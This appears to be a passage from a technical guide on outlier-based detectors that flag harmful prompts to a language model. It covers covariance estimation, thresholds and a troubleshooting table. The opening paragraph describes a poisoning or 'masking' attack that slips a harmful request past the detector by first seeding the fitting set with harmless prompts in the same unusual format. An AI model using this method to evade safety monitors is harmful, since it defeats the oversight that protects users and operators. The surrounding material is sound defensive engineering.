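An attacker could send many harmless prompts in an unusual format, wait for the builder to add them to the fitting set, and then use the same format for a harmful request. If some of the added prompts are harmful, they hide similar harmful prompts from the detector. Statisticians call this masking, which *Weighted likelihood estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2017) defines as missing an outlier because similar outliers are present.

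Before accepting an update, the builder should test harmful prompts in the new group's language or format and compare how many the whole system catches with and without the update. The builder should also recalibrate the threshold, including held-out prompts from the new group in the calibration set.

A more targeted option is to give the new group its own mean and keep the covariance unchanged. A prompt displaced in the opposite direction then keeps its high score. A mean estimated from 20 prompts is noisy, and the noise adds about d/20 to the group's scores, or 205 at d = 4096, so the group may need its own threshold. Linderman and colleagues use mixture models that also give each group its own covariance, and report that these models help most when groups differ in covariance and have few examples.

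### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| New familiar prompts score far above the fitting prompts | Too few fitting prompts per dimension | Shrink the covariance and set the threshold on held-out prompts |
| All fitting prompts have the same score | At most d + 1 fitting prompts | Shrink the covariance and ignore the fitting scores |
| AUROC falls as n approaches d, then recovers | A pseudo-inverse, or too little shrinkage | Choose α by held-out likelihood |
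| AUROC is exactly 0.5 with one example per class | The tied covariance is zero | Use a nearest-neighbour score or collect more examples |
| One coordinate dominates the variance | A massive activation | Standardize each coordinate before shrinking |
| A few familiar prompts have enormous scores | A coordinate that is constant in the fitting set | Remove constant coordinates |
| Short familiar prompts score higher than long ones | Averaging over tokens | Use the last token, or set thresholds by length |
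| AUROC is clearly below 0.5 | OOD prompts cluster more tightly than familiar ones | Flag unusually low scores too, or train on a few labelled examples |
| Far-OOD detection is good but near-OOD detection is poor | Uninformative variation, or hidden states that do not separate the groups | Try another layer or a relative distance |
| AUROC drops once prompts have matching lengths or formats | The detector relies on surface features | Match the test sets and use varied fitting prompts |
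| The best estimator changes from one repeat to the next | The gap is smaller than the noise | Use paired resampling and more test prompts |
| False alarms exceed the target | Calibration prompts from another source, or reused from fitting or tuning | Recalibrate on fresh prompts from deployment |
| There are almost no flags of any kind | OOD prompts in the calibration set, or cross-validation with too few prompts per fit | Inspect the highest scores and use leave-one-out scoring |
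| The detector flags nearly every prompt in one harmless language or format | The fitting set lacks that group | Add the group, then test harmful prompts of the same kind |
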